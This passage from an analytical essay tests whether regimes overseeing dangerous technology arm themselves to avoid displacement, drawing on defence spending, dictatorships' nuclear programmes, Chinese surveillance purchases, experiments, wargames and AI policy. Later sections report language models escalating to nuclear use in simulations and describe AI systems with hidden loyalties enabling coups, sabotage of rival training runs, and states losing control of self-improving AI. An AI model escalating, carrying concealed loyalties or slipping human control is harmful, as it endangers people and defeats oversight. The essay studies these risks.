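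In Richardson's terms, research spending had a much higher floor than procurement spending. The United States largely stopped replacing its weapons but kept paying to invent better ones, and by most estimates it still spent more on military research than all other countries combined. A state that wanted to stay ahead of challengers it couldn't yet identify might well do this. The Pentagon planners who wrote in 1992 about preventing a new rival would have had good reason to protect research funding first.

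There are more ordinary explanations. The armed forces had bought so much in the 1980s that they could postpone replacements for a decade, whereas a research team is hard to reassemble once it breaks up. Contractors and members of Congress also fought for their projects. The F-22 fighter programme began in 1981 to counter the next generation of Soviet aircraft and continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Supporters could defend it as insurance against an unknown future enemy, but the companies building it would have wanted it to continue anyway.

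After the attacks of September 2001, American military research spending rose steeply, and by 2003 it had passed its 1980s peak in real terms. No other state was then close to matching American forces. Two of the largest projects, the F-35 fighter and missile defence, had little to do with terrorism. Missile defence was aimed mainly at small hostile states such as North Korea, so rivalry explains some of the spending, but it was rivalry on a much smaller scale than in the Cold War.

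Among these statistics, the record after 1991 best supports the claim. Rivalry can't account for most of the research that continued, which leaves fear of future challengers and bureaucratic momentum as explanations. Spending totals can't show how much each contributed, but a breakdown by project might. If momentum was the main cause, the projects that survived should have been those with the most jobs in the most congressional districts. If planners were worried about being displaced, they should have cut some politically well-connected projects to pay for research against weapons that a future challenger might choose. Even in this period the United States was not without rivals, since it still had to consider a nuclear-armed Russia and, by the end, a rising China.

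### Personal rulers and the bomb

Many governments have more to fear from their own officers than from a foreign power. In *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) asked whether this affects which governments try to build nuclear weapons. They distinguished national security from regime security, which is the survival of whoever currently rules. Earlier studies had found that democracies and dictatorships pursued the bomb at similar rates. Way and Weeks thought those studies had grouped together very different kinds of dictatorship.

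"Personalist" rulers dominate the army, the ruling party and the rest of the state. They have reason to keep the army weak, because competent generals could remove them. Saddam Hussein restricted his commanders so heavily that Iraqi units could barely train together. But a weak army invites foreign intervention. A nuclear programme can deter an invader while putting the new power in the hands of scientists, who are less likely than generals to stage a coup. Personalist rulers also have few colleagues able to object to the programme's cost or to the sanctions that may follow.

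Way and Weeks classified regimes from 1946 to 2009. For years up to 1999, they used an index of eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. For later years, they relied on another scholar's classification. Because experts disagree about which states had weapons programmes and when, they ran every analysis on two sets of dates.

| | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
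|---|---|---|
| Personalist regimes: share of years spent pursuing the bomb | 7% | 5.4% |
| All other regimes: share of years | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds for personalist regimes relative to others, with controls | 4.95 | 6.11 |
| Programmes started | 17 | 15 |

The odds come from models that control for income, military resources and the number of neighbouring states, and exclude countries with very small economies. Way and Weeks deliberately did not control for past disputes in their main models, because personalist rulers get into more disputes and controlling for them would remove part of the effect of personal rule. The result held when they added measures of past disputes, and when they dropped Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea one at a time.

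A personalist regime might also spend more years pursuing a bomb because it is bad at building one. Libya tried from 1970 to 2003 and never succeeded. Way and Weeks therefore separately analysed when programmes began. In one version, personalist regimes were about two and a half times as likely as others to start a programme in a given year. Because so few programmes began, this estimate is much less certain, and some versions are significant only at the 10 per cent level.

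Way and Weeks (2014) kept the same explanation in the published article, but their statistics don't test it directly. Rulers who felt safe could show the same association because they faced fewer constraints or wanted prestige. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), Mark Bell checked many proposed causes and found that few held up across different models or helped predict new cases. His finding should lower confidence in any single result drawn from so few programmes.

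Cameron Brown, Christopher Fariss and Blake McMahon came closer to testing the mechanism in *Recouping after Coup-proofing* (2016). They found that governments that weakened their armies to prevent coups were more likely to turn to unconventional weapons. Later work suggests that former rebels are more likely to seek nuclear weapons once in office, while Taku Yukawa found that leaders who had studied in Western countries were less likely to pursue nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If leaders' beliefs matter this much, two regimes that equally fear displacement could make different choices.

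The findings on personalist rulers support a limited kind of displacement motive. Nuclear weapons mainly ward off foreign intervention, a danger that is hard to separate from rivalry, and would be little use against a palace coup. Chemical weapons are better suited to use against enemies at home. Gregory Koblentz has argued that Iraq's helped to protect Saddam from internal threats, and Iraqi forces used them on Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988. Personalist rulers were also defying the international rules on such weapons. A few bombs would have been enough to deter an invader, and nothing in the data suggests that these rulers wanted to be ahead of everybody else.

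These rulers also had trouble building the bomb they wanted. Braut-Hegghammer's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* compares Iraq and Libya, where the leaders dominated decisions at the expense of formal state institutions. Weak institutions made both programmes harder to manage, and both failed. A regime able to police dangerous technology across the world would need strong institutions. The rulers in this sample who most clearly feared displacement are therefore poor models for the overseer in Tabarrok's argument.

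### Unrest and facial recognition in China

The Chinese government has the administrative capacity that Iraq and Libya lacked, and it is unusually concerned about unrest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, asked whether local unrest leads the Chinese police to buy facial-recognition AI, and whether the purchases lead the suppliers to innovate. They counted 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in news reports from 2014 to 2020, then matched them with police purchases in nearly three million government contracts. Their basic equation is

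purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + place effect + quarter effect + controls.

The place effect removes lasting differences between prefectures (the level of government below a province), and the quarter effect removes changes that affected the whole country at once. With both adjustments, prefectures bought more than usual after having more unrest than usual. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest, or about 18 events in a quarter, was followed by an increase of 0.2 standard deviations in purchases, or roughly 0.7 of a contract.

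Something else, such as a local economic shock, might have raised both unrest and purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, because a thunderstorm can stop a protest but shouldn't affect police software budgets in any other way. Weather makes a difference only if people are ready to protest, so the researchers combined 18 weather measures with an indicator of unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, and used an algorithm to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. They then estimated how purchases responded to the part of unrest that these combinations predicted.

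This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Weather alone did not predict purchases, which supports the method. But the procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was only 0.24, so the true effect may be closer to the estimate from the simple comparison. The method would also fail if storms affected police budgets in some other way, though controlling for local output and government revenue barely changed the results.

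The technology seems to have reduced unrest. In prefectures whose police had accumulated more AI, weather that usually led to unrest led to less of it. Similar systems bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, and forces with more AI later hired fewer officers.

Within two years of a first police contract that followed above-average local unrest, a supplier had released about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent, and many were for commercial customers. It also became about three times as likely to begin exporting. Beraja and colleagues compared these firms with others that had won contracts from non-police agencies in the same conditions, to check that unrest or government connections weren't responsible. Police contracts issued in quiet periods also encouraged commercial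 software. Political fear therefore helps explain why the police bought the systems, but the purchases led to innovation whether or not fear prompted them.

This is the clearest statistical evidence that a government threatened from within will pay for technology that strengthens its control. It also fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, if the model is extended to include technology that makes a ruler harder to remove. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry.

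Purchases were only slightly higher before unrest and rose sharply in the quarter after it, so the police were mostly reacting to challengers who had already appeared, whereas Tabarrok's overseer arms itself in advance. Beijing may have done that too, through national surveillance projects that covered quiet places as well as restless ones. But the statistical method removes anything that affected the whole country at once, so we can't use it to estimate how much the government would have bought if nobody had protested.

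*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same team, found a similar pattern abroad. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest. China's willingness to sell is compatible with a wish for superiority, because the lead that matters for the Communist Party's position at home is over Chinese citizens. Selling cameras to foreign police forces neither reduces that lead nor threatens the Party's position, though a government guarding a lead over other states would restrict such exports.

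## Laboratory contests and simulated crises

In an experiment, researchers can change the threat and hold everything else fixed, which lets them test single links in Tabarrok's argument. They can't do this with China's recent history, because they can't observe what the police would have bought without the protests. The experiments described here test whether people overpay to keep what they hold and whether they attack a rival who is about to grow stronger. None gives an enforcer the choice of developing what it forbids, though a laboratory could easily offer it.

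### Paying to keep a position

The psychologist Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues study conflict with a game called the attacker–defender contest. In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* (2024), Romano, Gross and De Dreu ran it with people from 51 countries. Each player received 10 units of money, with one unit worth a minute of the average wage in the player's country. The attacker and the defender decided at the same time how many units to spend on the contest, and neither got those units back. If the attacker spent more, he took everything the defender had left. Otherwise both kept whatever they hadn't spent.

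Both players have to be unpredictable, because no single choice is best for either. A defender who always spent 3 units, for example, would lose everything to an attacker who spent 4. An attacker who spends 4 units instead of 3 also beats defenders who spent exactly 3, each of whom has 7 left to take. The extra unit therefore breaks even if defenders spend 3 one time in seven. By the same reasoning, a defender should spend y units with probability 1/(10 − y) for amounts from 0 to 5, and 6 units the remaining 15 per cent of the time, which averages 3.4 units. A similar calculation for the attacker gives an average of 2.6, with no attack 40 per cent of the time.

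In these contests, even players who care only about money should spend more on defence than on attack, because an attacker can stay out and keep all 10 units, while a defender can't opt out of being attacked. People generally do spend more when defending, but that alone doesn't show a special urge to keep what they have. Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist also outbids its challenger out of ordinary self-interest.

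The defender doesn't need superiority either, because a tie is enough. Spending more than 6 is wasteful, since no sensible attacker would spend that much. This counts against the second step of Tabarrok's argument, that an overseer needs a lead over everyone it governs, but only under rules that let the defender win ties. Romano and colleagues found that real players spend more than would maximise their earnings, but that attackers do this as well as defenders.

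Players spent more against compatriots than against foreigners or strangers, about 0.35 units more when attacking and about 0.28 more when defending. The researchers had expected people to go easier on their compatriots. In a version with 552 people in Kenya, where the groups were ethnic communities, only the difference in defence was statistically significant. These results suggest that a world government wouldn't relax just because it had no foreigners to fear. But the effect is tiny, since 0.28 units is worth about 17 seconds' pay.

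*Political games of attack and defence* (De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues, 2021) uses the same game to analyse conflicts over a political status quo, with defenders protecting it and attackers trying to change it. The comparison is reasonable, but the game leaves out most of what an overseer could do. A defender can't disarm the attacker beforehand or carry an advantage from one contest into the next. Defenders also spend their own money. In a group version described in *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans*, three attackers face three defenders, and each member would rather the others paid. Officials can avoid both problems by spending taxpayers' money, so laboratory results may understate how much a regime would spend.

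### The price of staying in charge

In the first step of Tabarrok's argument, the overseer has a practical reason to stay in power, because it can't prevent disasters after losing office. Officials might also want to stay in charge for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found a way to measure this desire in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*.

Each participant could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or hand both decisions to another player. Participants stated the minimum effort they would require from the other player to hand over the decisions. At that minimum, keeping control and giving it up were equally attractive to them, and each amounted to a lottery with known odds and prizes. The researchers later asked the same people to price the two lotteries with no decision attached. Most put a higher price on the lottery from handing over, so they had been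 giving up money to keep control. The gap averaged about 17 per cent, meaning that somebody with this preference would keep a decision worth 100 until another person could make it worth 117.

An overseer that valued control in the same way would keep its powers even when a successor would do the job somewhat better. What people would do to keep control also depends on why they value it. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) repeated the measurement in France and Japan with treatments that separated three possible reasons: not wanting to depend on others' decisions, wanting power over others, and wanting to rely on oneself. Only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country. This gives little support to the idea that officials seek superiority because they enjoy power, although laboratory volunteers may care less about power than people who have spent their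 careers pursuing it.

Most regimes also make decisions in groups. The value of a decision right is often close to zero for teams that agree easily and very high for teams that quarrel. A divided council might therefore be less willing to give up its powers than a united one.

These participants could only keep the right to decide or give it away. Nobody could take it from them, and they couldn't spend money to protect it. The results show that people value control, which the displacement motive requires, but not that they would arm to defend it.

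### Striking before a rival grows stronger

A longer future gives the challenger more reason to attack before the enforcer finishes its weapon. In the earlier example of Fearon and Powell's argument, attacking early was the better choice because future benefits were worth 90. If they were worth only 10, attacking would be worth 0.5 × 20 − 10 = 0, and the challenger would keep the peace.

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested this by having people divide a resource while their bargaining strength changed. Conflict became more likely as the chance of further rounds rose, whereas in many other games people cooperate more when they expect to meet again.

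McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, studied a case in which fighting changes the balance of power. Suppose, with invented figures, that two sides contest 10 units in each round and each spends 2 on arms. If they settle, they split the 10 units evenly and each nets 3 per round. If they fight, 4 of the first round's units are destroyed, but the winner takes the other 6 and then gets all 10 in every later round without having to arm again. If each side is equally likely to win, fighting is worth on average 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1 to each in the first round and 0.5 × 10 = 5 in every later one.

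| Rounds | Value of settling | Value of fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 |

Participants fought more often when the future mattered more, as the theory predicted. This is worrying when applied to a regime that plans for the distant future. Tabarrok's loyal overseer considers billions of future lives, so it would have a great deal to gain from permanently removing a challenger.

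The result depends on how much the fighting destroys. In *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on McBride and Skaperdas's work, damage grows with the amount of arms, and this makes cooperation more likely. In the example above, if war also halved the value of every later round, fighting would be worth 1 plus 2.5 for each later round and would never beat a settlement. Nuclear weapons could easily do that much damage, which gives even a far-sighted regime a reason to settle.

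These experiments are more relevant to preventive action than to weapons development. In Tingley's game, the rules change the players' strength, and neither player decides to build anything. An overseer considering a new weapon would have to choose whether to cause such a shift, knowing that others might attack before it was complete.

### Policymakers rehearse an AI race

Policy exercises use more realistic situations than laboratory games and often have more experienced players. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about AI, participants play states such as the United States and China, and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators who had run 43 games over four years reported that races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on cooperation. But the designers made the game to explore a race, so it can't show whether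 a government with no competitor would start one.

RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises about crises caused by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that RAND had run its Two Moonshots scenario six times by October 2025. Players advised the US president after learning that China would spend $200 billion to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had achieved AGI and asked the government for help.

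The players disagreed about whether to seek a lead. Those who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who worried more about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. All the players had the same briefing, so the difference came from their own judgement of which danger was greater. This is evidence for the rivalry motive, since the scenario included a named rival with a budget and a deadline.

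A second RAND exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), centred on biological threats that AI had helped to create, rather than on such a race. The 119 participants, spread over ten sessions, proposed measures including monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities, better disease surveillance and more intelligence work. These fit the knowledge motive, and they are what one would hope to hear from an overseer. However, participants were asked how to protect the country, not their own authority.

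Such exercises are also brief. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 people per session. The players can say what they would advise, but they have no laboratories to keep open and won't lose their jobs for advising restraint.

### Language models as heads of state

Researchers can run a simulated crisis thousands of times if language models play the governments. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, govern invented countries. Most of the models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

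More recent models also escalated readily. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Claude did so in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but twice because the simulation randomly made GPT-5.2's choice more extreme. No model chose any of the eight concession options.

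Some of Payne's scenarios pitted a declining power against a rising one, and the models' explanations in these games resemble the displacement motive. Claude, playing the declining power, wrote that accepting its rival's gains "would trigger cascade effects globally". In every game of this type, Payne found arguments for acting before the balance of power shifted. But the scenario cast one side as a declining hegemon and presented the other side's opportunity as one that might not come again, so the models may have been playing their assigned parts. The models also started with their arsenals, so the games test whether a threatened power will use the weapons it has, not whether a secure power will develop new ones.

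Small changes in the set-up made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different plots, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the plot.

The models' choices may also reflect their training texts. Payne suggests that Cold War writing on strategy, much of which treats small nuclear weapons as usable, may have shaped their behaviour. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. A government's interests don't change with the language of its briefing papers, so this result is better evidence about the influence of training texts than about how states behave.

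*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying an enforcer. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied which country made the decision. Eight American and Chinese models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

| Decision | Most and least forceful models | Prompts with the same answer all five times |
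|---|---|---|
| How far to escalate a crisis | GLM chose nuclear threats or use in 23% of answers, ERNIE in 8% | 43% |
| Whether to cooperate on arms control | GLM refused in 72%, ERNIE in 41% | 65% |
| How strongly to oppose another state's nuclear programme | DeepSeek chose the strongest action in 9%, Claude in under 1% | 63% |
| Whether to seek nuclear weapons | GLM sought them in about 1%; Claude, ERNIE and Gemini never did | 99% |

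The models almost never chose to acquire nuclear weapons, but several usually refused to limit the weapons or their spread. It is hard to tell whether these refusals reflect a wish to keep an existing lead, because the models could only refuse or cooperate. When Jensen and colleagues reran a few prompts and let the models reject both answers, the models did so in 14 of 24 arms control responses, each time proposing to cooperate if certain conditions were met.

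Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers to compare with the models' answers, which depended on the country. Nuclear threats or use made up 31 per cent of responses when North Korea was deciding and 10 per cent when the United States was. Some of this variation may reflect real policy, since a quarter of the responses for China in the rerun mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

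This benchmark has separate questions on opposing another state's nuclear programme and on seeking nuclear weapons. A model playing a state that wants to stop its neighbour's programme can do nothing, intervene moderately or forcefully, but it can't respond by starting its own.

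## Governments that oversee AI and also seek to lead in it

Governments that police AI can also build or buy it, unlike the models in those simulations. In the appendix to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), Tabarrok granted that companies probably put too much effort into making AI more capable, because a disaster would mostly harm other people. Benevolent planners could in theory help by slowing this work. But he thought governments were more likely to advance military uses of AI, or to protect large technology firms with entry barriers, stronger intellectual property rights and public contracts.

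### How the prediction has fared in the United States

The military part has come true. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, issued a strategy headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). In June President Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and spy agencies. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the new memorandum kept the previous one's language on human accountability and civil liberties but dropped the several layers of review it had required before deployment.

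The government has been harder on some large firms than Tabarrok expected. When Anthropic refused to relax its limits on certain military uses of its models, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented.

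Officials considered a general licensing system. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, floated the idea of approving AI models the way new medicines are approved, but met resistance from the industry and others in the White House. Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead invites companies to give the government early access to their most capable models, and states that nothing in its testing provisions authorises mandatory licensing.

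In practice, companies had less choice. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration sent Anthropic the export letter after failing to persuade it to pause a release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within weeks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created a de facto licensing system, since OpenAI also appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July, and the administration later lifted the restrictions on Anthropic. These delays are the closest the government has come to a slowdown, but they lasted only weeks and their stated purpose was to prepare defences.

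Some members of Congress want to go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

Tabarrok's prediction about American priorities was broadly right, but he based it on interest groups and on politicians who need quick results. Its success therefore does little to support his separate claim that an overseer arms itself because it fears being displaced.

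### An agency that tests models and hacks with them

The NSA's double role in computer security now extends to AI. Under Trump's order, the NSA director decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Companies may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners.

The agency also wants to use the models. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency was already experimenting with Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Officials told the New York Times that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see whether the model could find weaknesses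 in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations* relays a Financial Times report that the agency also used it for attacks, on the reasoning that adversaries would surely use such models too.

The knowledge motive accounts for some of this. In June a US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found flaws in the government's own classified systems (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026), so officials had an urgent reason to study it. But an agency that wanted only to protect people would presumably give its defenders the model first. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April the NSA had Mythos while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, did not. CISA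 got full access only in June, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). This order may reflect the staff cuts and turmoil at CISA more than any plan, though.

The NSA's two roles could also affect where it sets the threshold. A lower threshold would give the agency early access to more models. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the agency had set a lower threshold, because the tests are classified. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, an American policy group, complained in Breaking Defense (2026) that companies can decline the program but not the label, and that they cannot see or contest the test.

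Other parts of the system have also become secretive. The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the government had told the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, to stop publishing its findings. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd asked for publication to continue where possible, noting that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI had used them to warn about security flaws in Chinese models.

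Oppenheimer wanted his atomic agency to publish what it learned. An agency that wants to protect its technological lead has more reason to keep its findings secret, but there are other reasons for secrecy too. Detailed results could help attackers, and companies could train their models to pass a published test. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the dangerous tests classified while publishing a simpler screen that tells developers whether they face a review. If officials rejected such a compromise without giving a security reason, that would strengthen the suspicion that they had another motive, such as protecting their lead.

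Government agencies also compete with each other. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. Both sides stood to gain from getting the job, regardless of how serious the threat was.

None of this gives the NSA technological superiority over its potential rivals. Its head start over a company's other partners is at most 30 days, and Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* put the best open-source models less than a year behind the frontier. The companies create most of that lead, and the agency can lose access to their models, as parts of it temporarily did with Mythos 5 during the export dispute in June.

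The government has tried to reduce this dependence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system that American forces rely on. A government that feared domestic challengers would want such a rule, since a company able to switch off the army's software has some power over the state. But a government without that fear would also want it, just as any army would want assurance that a supplier couldn't cut off its ammunition.

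### Chips, open models and the size of the lead

American restrictions on chips are a clearer case of suppression. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough in some technologies, and that in advanced chips the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". His position closely matches the second step of Tabarrok's argument, although he was speaking about competition with existing states, above all China.

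Later policy has been less consistent. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which earlier rules had barred, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. But since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule closes a way for Chinese laboratories to rent chips abroad that they could not import. If overseeing AI made a government want the largest possible lead, its policy should have depended less on who was in office and what the buyer would pay.

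US policy on open-weight models is even harder to reconcile with a wish for superiority. Anybody can download and modify such a model, and its maker can't take it back, so a regime afraid of being displaced would worry about these models most. The White House nevertheless told developers in August that its testing programme would not cover open-weight models. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wants American open-source AI to become a leading choice around the world. This could increase American influence and sales, but it would also give the technology to possible challengers.

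### China and Britain

China's government has said that it wants both to lead in AI and to use it to keep order. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and called for closer cooperation between military and civilian research. It also described AI as irreplaceable for maintaining social stability, because the technology could detect shifts in public thinking and mood early.

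Chinese rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, protect the government's position more directly. Companies whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Their models must not produce content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The rules do not apply to organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so state and military laboratories can be exempt.

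This is much better evidence of fear of displacement than anything in the American documents. Officials restrict what citizens can do with the technology and value its use in watching them. Police purchases of facial recognition after local protests fit the same pattern. Here, officials want a lead over their own population. They treat foreigners differently, and have let Chinese companies release many of the world's best open-weight models.

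Britain mostly studies advanced AI rather than building it. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests companies' models before and after release. Just Security reports that the institute independently judged Mythos's hacking abilities a "step up" from those of other leading models. The institute depends on companies' cooperation and cannot block a release. In 2024 the government promised binding requirements for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

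Even so, the institute belongs to the same department that promotes the British AI industry, including through a "sovereign AI" unit with up to £500 million to spend. The armed forces plan to spend £1 billion on a network that uses AI to find targets faster. Ministers say the industrial spending is for growth and independence from foreign suppliers, and the military spending is mainly a response to Russia. Britain's aims may be modest because it cannot outspend the United States or China.

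### Who would be allowed to build

Proposals for international control differ mainly in who could still build the most advanced AI. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed giving one international laboratory the exclusive right to develop it, with member states enforcing a ban on everyone else. To prevent abuse, the members would control the laboratory jointly and divide the benefits fairly. Like the planned Atomic Development Authority, the laboratory would have a technological lead from its first day.

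In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also recommended a national project, on the scale of the Manhattan Project, to build artificial general intelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a state with a monopoly on such AI could "reshape world affairs on its own terms". They doubt the project would get that far, because satellites could easily find the site, many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and China would not wait to see how the winner used its power.

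A halt to AI development would also restrict the governments overseeing it. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted an agreement under which the United States, China and other members would cap the computing power used to train AI, including by their own governments, and open large groups of chips to inspection. Members could take escalating measures against a state that built superintelligence anyway. They would still need superior force to do so, but that force would not have to come from superior AI.

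Hendrycks and colleagues call a voluntary moratorium implausible because armed forces want the hazardous capabilities that would trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This is a strong objection to a voluntary pause, but a weaker one to a halt with inspectors and penalties. A more awkward problem is that if the halt broke down, whoever had the most chips could restart first, like a state that seized an atomic plant under the Baruch Plan. Most of the chips are currently in the United States.

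Hendrycks and colleagues prefer deterrence. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each power knows that if it tried to gain a monopoly, its rivals would wreck the project. They could begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting the training of its models, then launch cyberattacks on its power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Burying a data centre would not be a practical defence, because construction could take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the work in the meantime.

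How well this works depends on the number of capable rivals. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state would gain 100 from a successful monopoly and lose 40 if its project were wrecked, and that each rival independently has a 50 per cent chance of wrecking the project.

| Capable rivals | Chance that the project survives | Expected value of trying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 |
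| 2 | 25% | −5 |
| 3 | 12.5% | −22.5 |

A state with one rival should still try for supremacy, and deterrence begins to work only when there are two rivals. Threats of sabotage might also lead to the war that Katzke and Futerman fear, especially if a government mistook an ordinary data centre for a bid for supremacy. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to reduce that danger with inspections, some carried out by AI systems that report only whether a site complies.

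Mutual sabotage is the only one of these schemes with no central overseer, so there is none to capture. But the great powers would still oversee everyone else, keeping advanced chips from terrorists and "small pariah states" while adopting AI weapons themselves. The scheme would also do little to protect each power's citizens from their own government, since a foreign government has little reason to risk war over a surveillance system aimed at another country's population.

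### Could AI make a regime permanent?

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might create an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Past dictators needed soldiers, police and clerks, who could refuse orders or change sides. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. A small group might seize power if AI systems were loyal to its leader, if somebody had hidden such loyalties in them, or if only the group could use the most capable systems. A single secret project would make exclusive access more likely. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing capabilities among several bodies and building systems that refuse to help with a coup.

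A regime might also use AI to outlast its founders. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe how a regime could store its aims in digital form, have AI systems interpret and enforce them, and keep many copies that check one another for errors. This would prevent successors from drifting away from the original aims. Such a regime might last for millions of years if no outside power could overthrow it.

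If this is possible, AI would be the ideal technology for Tabarrok's overseer, because it could protect a ruler from rebels, generals and heirs at once. Acemoglu and Robinson's model, extended to technologies that strengthen the ruler, would predict that rulers adopt it eagerly. But AI is also one of the few weapons that might replace its owner without help from a challenger. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state that let AI systems improve themselves at full speed would probably lose control of them. Losing control would completely displace a regime whose main aim is to stay in power.

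They expect some officials to accept a risk of over 10 per cent of losing control if the alternative is falling behind a rival. For comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit at three in a million when the Manhattan Project's scientists wondered whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In the earlier illustration, where a regime loses 70 of its 100 if it is displaced and 1 if it runs a programme, a 10 per cent risk of losing everything is worth taking only if the chance that a rival gets the weapon first is above about 16 per cent. A world government that had already suppressed its challengers would have much less reason to take that risk, unless it badly overestimated them.

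### How much rivalry explains

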